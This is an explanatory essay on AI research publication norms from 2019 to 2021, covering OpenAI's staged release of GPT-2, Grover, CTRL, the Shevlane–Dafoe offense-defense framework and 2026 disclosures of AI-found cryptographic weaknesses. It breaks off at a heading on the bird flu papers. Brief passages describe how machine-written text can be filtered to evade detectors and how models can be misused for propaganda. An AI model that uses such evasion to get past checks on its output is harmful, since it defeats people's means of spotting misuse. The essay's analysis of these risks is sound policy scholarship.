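# Publication norms for AI research, 2019–2021, and the part company researchers played in them

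## How AI research was published before 2019

Publication norms for AI research are the shared expectations, written or unwritten, about what researchers release, when, to whom and with what warnings. Until 2019 the field had one strong norm, to publish openly. Between 2019 and 2021 several groups tried to add a second norm, that researchers should think about misuse and other harm before they release a result and write about it when they do. The two main attempts came from the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016, and from NeurIPS, an annual machine learning conference, which for one year required every submission to discuss its possible effects on society. Company employees took part in both attempts.

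Nearly all of the argument concerned machine learning, the part of AI in which software improves at a task through experience.

### How a result reached the world

A team can release or withhold each part of a machine learning result separately. The paper usually comes first. Its authors often post it on the free server arXiv as a preprint, a version that no reviewer has yet checked, and also submit it to a conference, which takes longer. For the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, then still abbreviated NIPS, authors submitted by 18 May and heard the decision on 5 September, according to NIPS's *Reviewer, AC & SAC Guidelines* (2018). By then readers could have had the preprint for months.

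Researchers may release a paper with its program code, the training data, and the trained model itself, a file of numbers that anyone with suitable software and hardware can run. The Partnership on AI's guidance for researchers also lists a user interface or API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it.

The idea, code, data and trained model behind a result are useful to different people. A rival researcher may need only the idea, while someone checking a claim wants the code and the data. A start-up, a hobbyist or a fraudster gets most from the trained model, because the original team has already paid to train it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of openness, from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), to source code with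 trained models and tutorials. The more of this a team releases, the less skill an outsider needs to reproduce the result. Some groups published an algorithm's source code but left out the hyperparameters, the settings that make it work well. The type of code matters too. PAI's guidance contrasts code that trains a model on a single graphics chip with code that scales easily to hundreds of them, which is far more useful to a malicious user.

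Most teams usually shared much of their work. Brundage and colleagues found that the field's norms strongly favoured openness, with researchers sharing anything from rough designs to full source code. They thought this clearly helped researchers collaborate and build on each other's work, and helped theoretical progress pass quickly into applications. The Partnership on AI counts the move to open-access publishing among the field's major successes, because researchers made it despite considerable pressure to use closed academic journals. Openness also lets others repeat experiments and catch errors, and it lets newcomers learn the field. There is also a safety argument for openness, because people need to know how a harmful technique works to build defences against it.

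Researchers and companies also had self-interested reasons to be open. Academic careers depend on publication, and a company that gives away its software tools can gain reputation and market position if other developers come to rely on them. Brundage and colleagues observed that when AI researchers withheld something, it was usually to protect intellectual property, for example to keep a competitor from reaching the next result first.

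### Who sets the rules at NeurIPS

Much of machine learning's peer review happens at conferences, and NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the largest. Volunteers run it at several levels. In 2018 each reviewer read four to six submissions. An area chair oversaw about 20 submissions, recommended reviewers for them, led the discussion and wrote a summary explaining the proposed decision. Each senior area chair supervised about seven area chairs and tried to keep their standards consistent. The program chairs ran the process and made the final decisions with the senior area chairs. Paper authorship was hidden from reviewers and area chairs but visible to senior area chairs and program chairs, which allowed them to catch conflicts of interest.

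One or two general chairs run the NeurIPS conference, and the Board of the NeurIPS foundation oversees them. The Board exercises its influence largely through appointments. According to NeurIPS (2026), the Board appointed a senior program chair for the 2026 conference, who then assembled the team of program chairs. The general chairs chose the other organizers from nominations and recommendations, and the Board reviewed their choices. Program chairs change from year to year, so a new team may not keep a rule that the previous one wrote.

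A conference's submission rules apply to everyone who submits a paper, including the majority whose papers are rejected, so at a large conference one new question on the form reaches thousands of teams in universities and companies. The NeurIPS 2021 program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that the conference had received over 9,400 full papers in 2020 and that submissions had grown by roughly 40% a year for five years. That rate implies about 2,400 papers in 2016. Conferences also borrow from each other. Beygelzimer and colleagues took ideas, and in places exact wording, from earlier checklists and other conferences' guidelines, including the ethics questions of the language-technology conference NAACL.

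Conferences can set terms only for work submitted to them, so a company can announce a system in a blog post or upload its code without a reviewer's approval.

### The Partnership on AI

PAI could in principle address that wider group because it included the companies themselves. Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its AI laboratory DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) gave its aims as advancing public understanding of AI and formulating best practices on the field's hardest ethical issues. The founders included Suleyman, who represented DeepMind and Google, and two prominent researchers, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

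Apple joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) in January 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that the new board would also include representatives of OpenAI, the MacArthur Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Peterson Institute for International Economics, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, and the board formally met this requirement with six of each. But one of the nonprofit seats belonged to OpenAI, an AI laboratory that was then a nonprofit, so organizations in the business of building AI systems held seven of the twelve seats.

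The membership soon grew much broader than the board. The Partnership on AI announced that twenty-two organizations joined in May 2017, including Intel and Sony but also Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It had more than 80 members by November 2018, according to its *Building a Community of Practice* (2018), and the BBC and The New York Times were among those that joined that month. Its *Annual Report 2025* still lists all the founding companies as partners, along with universities, charities and news organizations.

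The Partnership on AI's (PAI's) independence from its funders is harder to establish. Its *Transparency and Governance* page names Apple and the five founding companies as the source of its original multi-year grants, and company members still contribute every year. By PAI's own account, its main corporate funding is general support with no conditions attached, and its directors do not decide the substance of individual projects. The same page credits a coalition of companies, civil society organizations and universities with creating PAI, but the 2016 announcement and PAI's own *Progress Through Partnership* timeline name only companies. In any case, PAI convenes people and makes recommendations, but cannot compel its members to publish or withhold anything.

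### Integrity, ethics and consequences

People arguing about "responsible research" often meant different things by the term. An appendix to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) distinguishes several of these meanings, three of which are relevant here.

Research integrity means reporting work honestly and completely, so that others can repeat it and get the same result. A team that omits information needed to reproduce its experiment falls short of this standard, even if the experiment is harmless.

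Research ethics concerns how researchers treat people during their research. One of PAI's examples is telling users about the systems used in a study. PAI cites Facebook's secret experiment on its users' moods, which drew wide press coverage in 2014, as a case where researchers failed to do this.

Downstream consequences are the effects research has on society once others apply it. Facial recognition is the standard example. A team could report its system's accuracy honestly, use only photographs of people who had consented, and still give a government a better tool for watching a vulnerable minority.

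The Partnership on AI concedes that its definitions are not yet established and that the categories overlap. Pressure to publish fast, for instance, lowers the quality of papers and leaves researchers less time to think about how others might use them. Still, the distinction explains much of the later trouble. Peer review already dealt with integrity, at least in part. Many universities also had institutional review boards, committees that protect the people who take part in studies, which generally review projects before they begin. Neither arrangement made anyone responsible for considering what would happen after publication.

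### The first calls for restraint

The most prominent early attempt to ask that question began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held it to discuss how "bad actors" might use AI. A year later, they and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report covered only deliberate harm, using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its scenarios included automated phishing, drone attacks and machine-made propaganda.

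They were cautious about openness. They asked whether it might sometimes be right to delay publishing a finding for security reasons, or not to publish it at all, and said explicitly that they were offering mechanisms for study, not a settled policy.

One mechanism proposed by Brundage and colleagues was pre-publication risk assessment. Before releasing work in a sensitive area, a team would consider what could happen if the capability became widely available, and decide on that basis how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud but security researchers might also need to test defences. Computer security already had similar practices, and the proposal was for AI researchers to learn from them.

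Another option was central access, in which a provider would keep the model on its own machines and let customers use it remotely. The provider could then limit how fast customers used the model and ban malicious uses in its terms. The authors saw several drawbacks. Central access would hide the underlying technology from well-meaning researchers as well as malicious users, and an attacker might reconstruct the model by sending it enough queries. It would also concentrate AI services in a few organizations, and some people at the workshop thought such concentration was the biggest threat AI posed.

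The authors also suggested sharing certain results only with organizations that met security and ethical criteria, much as companies already exchange information about cyberattacks within closed groups. They imagined institutions that would hold back a paper until safeguards existed while preserving the researchers' claim to have made the discovery first, so that the delay would not hurt their careers.

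They did not expect secrecy to work on its own, because some people would ignore the restrictions and a well-resourced adversary could steal the code. They expected it to help mainly against less capable attackers. They also saw that a company might cite misuse to justify restrictions really meant to protect its advantage over competitors, so they asked anyone who introduced new restrictions to state the reasons publicly. That seems a sensible safeguard, though it depends on outsiders being able to judge a danger whose details they may not see.

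The authors' affiliations matter for the later dispute over company influence. Of the 26 authors, 17 gave a university affiliation, and 11 of those worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of the three institutes that had organized the workshop. Three came from OpenAI, two from the security company Endgame and four from other nonprofits. None worked for Google, Facebook or Microsoft, although employees of Google, DeepMind and Microsoft had attended the workshop. So the call for restraint came mainly from academics who studied catastrophic risk, and OpenAI was the only AI laboratory represented. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) listed pre-publication risk assessment among the potential solutions, and its authors wrote that OpenAI had spent two years working out its internal policies and would now take the discussion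 to a wider audience.

In the same year a group of computer scientists proposed using peer review to make authors discuss the negative effects of their work. NeurIPS had no such requirement at the start of 2019. Its new requirements for authors that year, a code submission policy and a reproducibility checklist, concerned research integrity. The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2019) had 14 items, covering subjects such as the paper's contributions, its code and whether the reviewer had already seen it online, but none concerned harm to society. Reviewers had to estimate a paper's impact, but only on "researchers and practitioners".

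## 2019: the GPT-2 dispute and the comparison with computer security

In February 2019 OpenAI tried, on its own model GPT-2, something close to the pre-publication risk assessment that Brundage and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more in mostly coherent English, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

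OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) said that outsiders would get a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2, and code for producing text with it. OpenAI kept back the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its staff worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. They called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, is the computer security practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. The staff wrote that they were unsure the decision was right, and they knew that some other researchers could build the same thing. But they believed that withholding the model would limit who could release one at first and give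 the field time to discuss the implications. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people soon associated with GPT-2. Miles Brundage, who had by then moved from Oxford to OpenAI, was one of the announcement's seven authors.

OpenAI then released larger versions in steps, which it called staged release. By OpenAI's later count, the February version had 124 million parameters (weights), the usual measure of a model's size. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August, and Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research. Before the May release, its staff considered, among other things, how easily people could use the model, how soon others would replicate it and whether anyone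 was already misusing it. Within months, OpenAI was discussing publication norms with the Partnership on AI.

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) recorded that many prominent researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. One of them, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding it was either futile or a way to get press coverage. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some people saw the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI against the objection that Photoshop had already made fakery possible, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

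### Three teams that released their models

In June 2019, a team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news articles. Anyone could download the code and the smaller versions, and more than 30 research teams applied for and received the largest. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, explained the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought existing models were too weak to do much damage, because their articles were recognizably machine-written over several paragraphs and a propagandist would have to steer them by hand to keep the text on message. He also argued that secrecy would not stop a serious adversary, since training the largest Grover cost only $35,000 and a government could pay for something bigger. Defenders needed the weights, he wrote, both to study what an adversary would do, which computer security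 researchers call threat modelling, and to detect fake articles, since Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92–97% accuracy.

The argument from weakness justified releasing Grover in 2019, but it stops applying once a model is good enough to fool people, and Zellers wrote that the true danger lay in bigger models. He was also uneasy about his team's procedure for sharing the largest version. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and the team had made up the rules alone. He wanted the whole field to agree on norms, and suggested that reviewers might vote on whether a team should release its weights.

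In September 2019, Salesforce, a business software company, immediately published full-sized versions of its new language model, CTRL. With 1.6 billion parameters, CTRL was slightly larger than the GPT-2 model that OpenAI was still withholding. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, had earlier criticized OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous, according to Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). When he presented CTRL, he accepted that there were dangers and treated them as a reason for more openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* explicitly draws the comparison with information security, arguing that researchers need access to such tools to expose and guard against misuse.

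Socher may simply have changed his mind in the intervening months. Still, he favoured release both when he thought the models harmless and when he thought them dangerous, and such reasoning can't help anyone decide which models to hold back. CTRL also weakened part of the case for Grover. Zellers had said that propagandists lacked control, but CTRL let users steer its output with "control codes" that named a genre or imitated the web address of a news story.

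Salesforce researchers ran an exercise to imagine malicious uses of their model, and experts at the Partnership on AI and outside members of the company's ethics council reviewed it before release. In the accompanying paper, *CTRL* (2019), the team argued that voluntary moratoriums had historically failed to govern technologies with many uses, and said it preferred to bring outside views into the decision.

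In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues to replicate the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They announced the replication in *OpenGPT-2* and put the weights online. Neither student had worked on language models before. They estimated the cost of the computing at $50,000, and Google supplied theirs. On most datasets, their copy predicted text about as well as the original. They reasoned that if two newcomers could replicate the model, so could an overwhelming number of other people, and that OpenAI's delay in releasing it was therefore protecting nobody.

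Gokaslan and Cohen's replication showed only that replication is easy once other teams have published. They started from Grover's published code, kept most of its settings, and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's own description of how it had chosen its web pages. Groups that could copy GPT-2 also did not always release their copies. Earlier that August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had considered releasing the large version and decided against it. This informal restraint lasted about six months, until the Brown students released their model.

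### What each side borrowed

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes it. The company writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Organizations that specialize in coordination, such as computer emergency response teams, may carry messages between the two. The researcher publishes the finding once the company has had time to prepare the patch.

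OpenAI borrowed the delay from this practice. Its critics drew on beliefs common in computer security: attackers will find the flaw anyway, defenders have to understand an attack to stop it, and "security through obscurity", relying on attackers' ignorance, does not work. Gokaslan also criticized the length of OpenAI's delay, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. The fast.ai essay *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) takes its title from the same field, where a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software maker has had time to fix it. The essay mostly presents the case for release, though its author claimed no final answer.

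Shevlane and Dafoe list the features of software that make these beliefs reasonable. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Downloaded programs often update themselves over the internet, and a correction to a website takes effect at once. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a given flaw without help, since there is a constant supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. A researcher who publishes after the patch is ready therefore gives attackers little useful information and has already helped everyone else.

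GPT-2 had no equivalent of the software maker who could fix a reported flaw. OpenAI warned the public, but misuse of a text generator exploits people's habit of trusting fluent prose, which no company can fix with a software update. The closest thing to private notification was OpenAI's sharing of the larger models with research partners, who could study the problem but could not patch it.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

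Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked when the lessons of one field carry over to another. Their central concept, the offense-defense balance of knowledge, is whether a published result helps people who would cause harm more than people who would prevent it. They adapted it from international relations, where scholars ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun favours attack or defence. Their analysis covers deliberate misuse, largely sets aside accidents, and does not count the ordinary benefits of science, so a result could fail their test and still deserve publication.

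The analysis of attackers begins with "counterfactual possession", meaning whether they would get the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves or get it from another attacker who has. The more likely this is, the less difference publishing makes.

Researchers often argue that another team will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument, along with the similar claim that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. They write that a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" To see why, suppose five laboratories reach the same dangerous result, and all five would prefer that nobody published it. If each expects the other four to publish, each concludes that its own restraint is pointless, and all five publish.

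The rule suits a field that is choosing a norm, as this one was in 2019. It is less convincing for a laboratory acting alone. If a competitor is certain to publish the next day and cannot be persuaded to wait, a laboratory that withholds its own work delays publication by only one day. OpenAI's reasons for its May release included the likelihood that others would replicate its work, a consideration that Shevlane and Dafoe would have ruled out.

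Attackers must also notice the research, understand it and be able to use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others require substantial additional money and skill to apply. Defensive research can also help attackers, since the design of a detector may teach them how to avoid detection.

Together these points imply that publication matters most to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Less capable people can't use the knowledge, and the most capable would have found it themselves.

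The zone depends on the type of material, since ideas, code and trained weights are useful to different people. Releasing GPT-2's weights, for example, would have mattered little to a government that could pay to train its own model, but a good deal to a spammer who could not. Knowledge that only a handful of the world's best scientists could produce is at one extreme, where even very capable attackers gain from publication. Ready-made attack programs that almost anyone can run are at the other.

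Shevlane and Dafoe again ask which defenders would have had the knowledge without publication and which could use it. A paper may contain a defensive idea or only warn of a danger, and a warning helps little if everyone can already see the danger. Publication helps more if it prompts many people to look for a solution, but a solution has to exist. Sometimes the weakness is so basic to a system that nobody can remove it without giving up the system, and sometimes the attack overwhelms any defence. Someone also has to spread the solution. A website's owner can do this centrally, but getting millions of people to change their locks or habits will take years.

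These conditions fail badly in nuclear engineering. If scientists had openly published their work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, it would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but done little to help them protect their own, because centrifuge designs are of no use in building shelters.

The framework assigns no weights and produces no score, and two careful people could fill it in differently. It is still more useful than a general belief in openness or caution, because it turns the disagreement into questions about particular facts.

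### A program, a lock and a text generator

In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a method for working out a building's master key, which opens every door, from a single ordinary key. He knew of no simple and complete fix short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe interpreted the dispute as a clash between two professions whose habits suited different problems.

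The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to Blaze's discovery, an ordinary software flaw and GPT-2. They discuss all three cases but do not grade them this way, and the entries on what burglars could do are inferences from Blaze's method.

| Question | Flaw in a program | Flaw in master-key locks | Text generator such as GPT-2 in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful | A lock specialist might, but most burglars would not | Some governments probably would, small groups less often |
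| Could they use it? | Easily, if someone publishes a ready-made attack | Yes, starting from one ordinary key | Easily with the weights; otherwise they need skill and tens of thousands of dollars |
| What do defenders learn? | Which code to change | That their locks are unsafe | What machine-written text looks like, and a basis for detectors |
| Is there a good fix? | Usually, within weeks | Only giving up master keys | Only in part, through detectors that make mistakes |
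| Can the fix spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, one building at a time | Platforms can install detectors, but readers have to change their habits |
| Likely effect of publishing | Helps defenders once the patch is ready | Helps burglars until owners replace the locks | Uncertain, and less favourable to defenders than a software flaw |

GPT-2 looks rather like a software flaw in the first three rows, which is why the comparison appealed to so many researchers, but the two cases differ when it comes to the fix.

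### How the conclusion has held up

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security more than help it in "a significant fraction" of AI cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They did not claim that publication usually does harm.

Their main reason is that AI imitates things people do, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social life. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognizing people by their voices is useful, and nobody can patch it away. Warning people to be suspicious may also stop them from believing true information. They also argue that the defenders are often large platforms such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and might well have discovered the idea themselves, so they learn less from a publication than a small-time attacker does.

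The Grover team replied that defenders could detect machine-written text. In August 2019, however, OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of text from the full GPT-2, which OpenAI judged too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

A hypothetical example shows why 95% accuracy is so poor. On a site with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 that people wrote. Only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990, so about 91% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

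Attackers can also adapt. The Grover team found that when it discarded the articles its detector had caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can filter articles the same way before posting any. OpenAI knew this when it released its detector. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a detector for telephone calls might have to monitor everybody's conversations. All these figures concern the models of 2019, and OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew. Any detector that looks for something rare still has the problem of false accusations.

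The evidence of actual harm was much weaker. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Research did show a potential for misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The absence of visible misuse over nine months is weak evidence about the full model, because OpenAI withheld it for all of that time. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

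The Cornell results also raise doubts about the last stage of the delay, because most of the risk that the test could measure was already present in the version OpenAI had released in August. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

Withholding could never have worked for long, because the cost of training kept falling. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how anyone renting a suitable server could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. OpenAI had released that version at the start, and the full model costs more to train, but the trend is clear. This matters less to Shevlane and Dafoe's argument than it seems to, because even a temporary delay can help if defenders use the time. Shevlane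 and Dafoe had also recommended judging a line of research by the models that would follow from it. By the time they wrote, Grover and CTRL had already begun to solve the lack of control that, according to critics, kept GPT-2 from being useful for disinformation.

In June 2024, Jack Clark, one of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, looked back at the episode and warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy when nobody can be sure how severe their effects will be (Willison, 2024). He still supported the announcement's call for governments to monitor AI's progress systematically.

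By 2026 the assumption that disclosure favours defenders also looked weaker in computer security itself. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported a letter in which AI companies and others wrote that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years. They also predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, and spoke of a "defenders' window", which suggests that they expected the advantage to be temporary. Patches still work as they did in 2019, but the time available to write and install them is changing.

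Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with computer security has therefore held up better than any prediction of harm from GPT-2. The record supports their view that social habits are hard to patch and that detection is a weak substitute. It does not show how often publication made matters worse, because OpenAI released the full model and there is no way to observe what would have happened had it stayed secret.

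### Openness and prudence

In 2019, Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Aviv Ovadya, of the Thoughtful Technology Project, tried to make this argument less polarized. They started from the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI. One principle is that access should be restricted when misuse is highly probable and endangers public health or safety. Another is that AI research should remain open to all, so anyone who accepts both has to decide what to do when they conflict.

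Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that most people on both sides valued openness and safety but disagreed about facts. Some worried most about malicious users, and others about the concentration of power in a few rich laboratories. Some thought that restricting a release would only delay the inevitable, while others thought that a delay could give defenders valuable time. They also disagreed about whether much more dangerous systems would arrive soon. A researcher who expects this has reason to practise careful release now, even on a fairly harmless model. This disagreement explains a good deal of the GPT-2 dispute. OpenAI described its decision as an experiment for later cases, while many critics judged the decision by what GPT-2 could do.

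An earlier paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), looks more closely at how research turns into harm. A malicious person has to learn of a capability and believe in it, turn it into something usable, and find it profitable enough to continue. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions on video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy product, which made harmful use much less likely. Its researchers had not shared their code. Once a tool is easy to use and profitable to misuse, however, the change generally can't be reversed. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "access ratchet", and it counters the common argument that a technique must be safe because nobody has misused it yet.

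They also distinguish between the hazard of a finished tool, the hazard of detailed data, and the "attention hazard" of pointing out that a crime is possible. Measures against one can make another worse. OpenAI, for example, kept the tool out of circulation, but the list of possible misuses in its announcement and the worldwide press coverage advertised the idea.

Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted people to consider what to release, when and to whom, instead of arguing about whether to release. A team could withhold parts of a result or limit who receives it, options that Brundage and colleagues had already discussed. It could also wait for a fixed period, reassess the risk every two months, or hold a model back until somebody else replicates it. Google had said publicly that it reviewed research for potential abuse before releasing it.

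They acknowledged several obstacles. Two harmless papers can become dangerous in combination. Research often advances in steps so small that no single step is an obvious place to stop. The goal of a whole field may itself be dangerous. For example, a system that talks convincingly can comfort people or manipulate them. A group that ignores the agreement may also gain an advantage over those that keep it.

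The two papers deliberately list options without giving a rule for choosing among them. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supplies part of that rule by helping a team judge when a given kind of release is wise. Neither Shevlane and Dafoe nor Whittlestone and Ovadya settled who should decide, but the latter wanted established procedures and outside institutions, partly to guard against the self-serving secrecy that Brundage and colleagues had warned of. Both pairs also looked for models outside computer security, including in biology, where specialist organizations classify microorganisms by risk.

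The disagreement about openness has continued. Guo argued in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) that the practices and benefits of open-source software do not fully transfer to AI. Participants in the discussions behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) still disagreed over whether openness should be mandatory or conditional.

### Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026

In 2026 AI companies faced a disclosure problem that fitted the computer security model much better than GPT-2 had, because their models had found actual flaws in the mathematical methods that keep online data private.

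In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the AI company's researchers had found with one of its models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the choice to publish was easy, because neither attack affected any system in use and cryptographers could study the results without putting anyone's data at risk.

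Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described a different kind of finding in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. They also announced stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

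Judged by Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, the case for a delay is stronger here than it was for GPT-2. The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, offer a fix because they rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Adopting them is slow, though. The two companies have brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. The one-month delay that Gokaslan had held up as normal for software would be far too short. But the weaknesses may not stay secret until the migration is finished. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which suggests a third could, and the companies note that laboratories outside the US also do such research.

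Announcing that weaknesses exist without describing them also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Outside cryptographers also cannot check the companies' assurances while the methods remain secret.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, had addressed the question a day before the joint statement, which cites her. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) was a response to the first official warnings, of 2 December. She considers responsible disclosure essential for discoveries that could threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess them and prepare, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that mathematical discoveries will not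 stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, so a slowdown would not keep adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

The companies cite her to support continuing their research. Her essay also attributes the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open inquiry and independent peer review, and outsiders can't review methods they haven't seen. Coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication, but the joint statement sets no date for publishing.

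## 2011–2026: the rules for dangerous biology as a model for AI

Coordinated disclosure works in computer security because somebody can usually write a patch. Biologists who study dangerous viruses often have no equivalent, which made their field look like a closer match for AI than computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed to HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. Publishing how to make such a virus does little to help defenders, because they can't use the knowledge to protect people.

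Biologists had also argued in public for years about whether particular papers should be published. Brundage and colleagues saw that debate as a model of healthy discussion. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) wanted machine learning researchers to start a similar debate, since people could easily misuse systems that generate video and text, analyse personalities or find software flaws.

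Biology, however, had no settled system for withholding results. Its advisory board had no legal powers, and in the field's two best-known disputes of the 2010s, journals published the papers in full.

### How biologists handle risky results

Dual-use research has legitimate purposes, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm. Much of biology fits that description, so US policy singles out a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern". This covers work reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied to threaten health, crops, animals or the environment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, drew up this definition in 2007, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025).

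Oversight can take place in the laboratory, at the funding agency or at the journal. Laboratories follow biosafety levels. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sort microorganisms by risk and set procedures for each level. At level 1, people work at an open bench. At level 4, which covers Ebola, they wear special clothing, enter through an airlock and treat their waste separately. A safety officer in the laboratory enforces the rules, and outside auditors check compliance, usually without notice. Biosafety levels cover the safe handling of organisms but not publication, so a team can do an experiment under the strictest containment and still publish every detail.

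A funding agency can refuse to pay for an experiment or can attach conditions to the money. This is the strongest form of control because it applies before the result exists, but it covers only scientists who need the agency's money.

Journals review the work last. An editor can reject a risky paper, ask for cuts or seek advice, which in the United States may come from the NSABB. The board has 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, and nonvoting members from 15 federal agencies and departments, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The board cannot stop a journal from publishing a paper or order changes to it.

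### The bird flu papers

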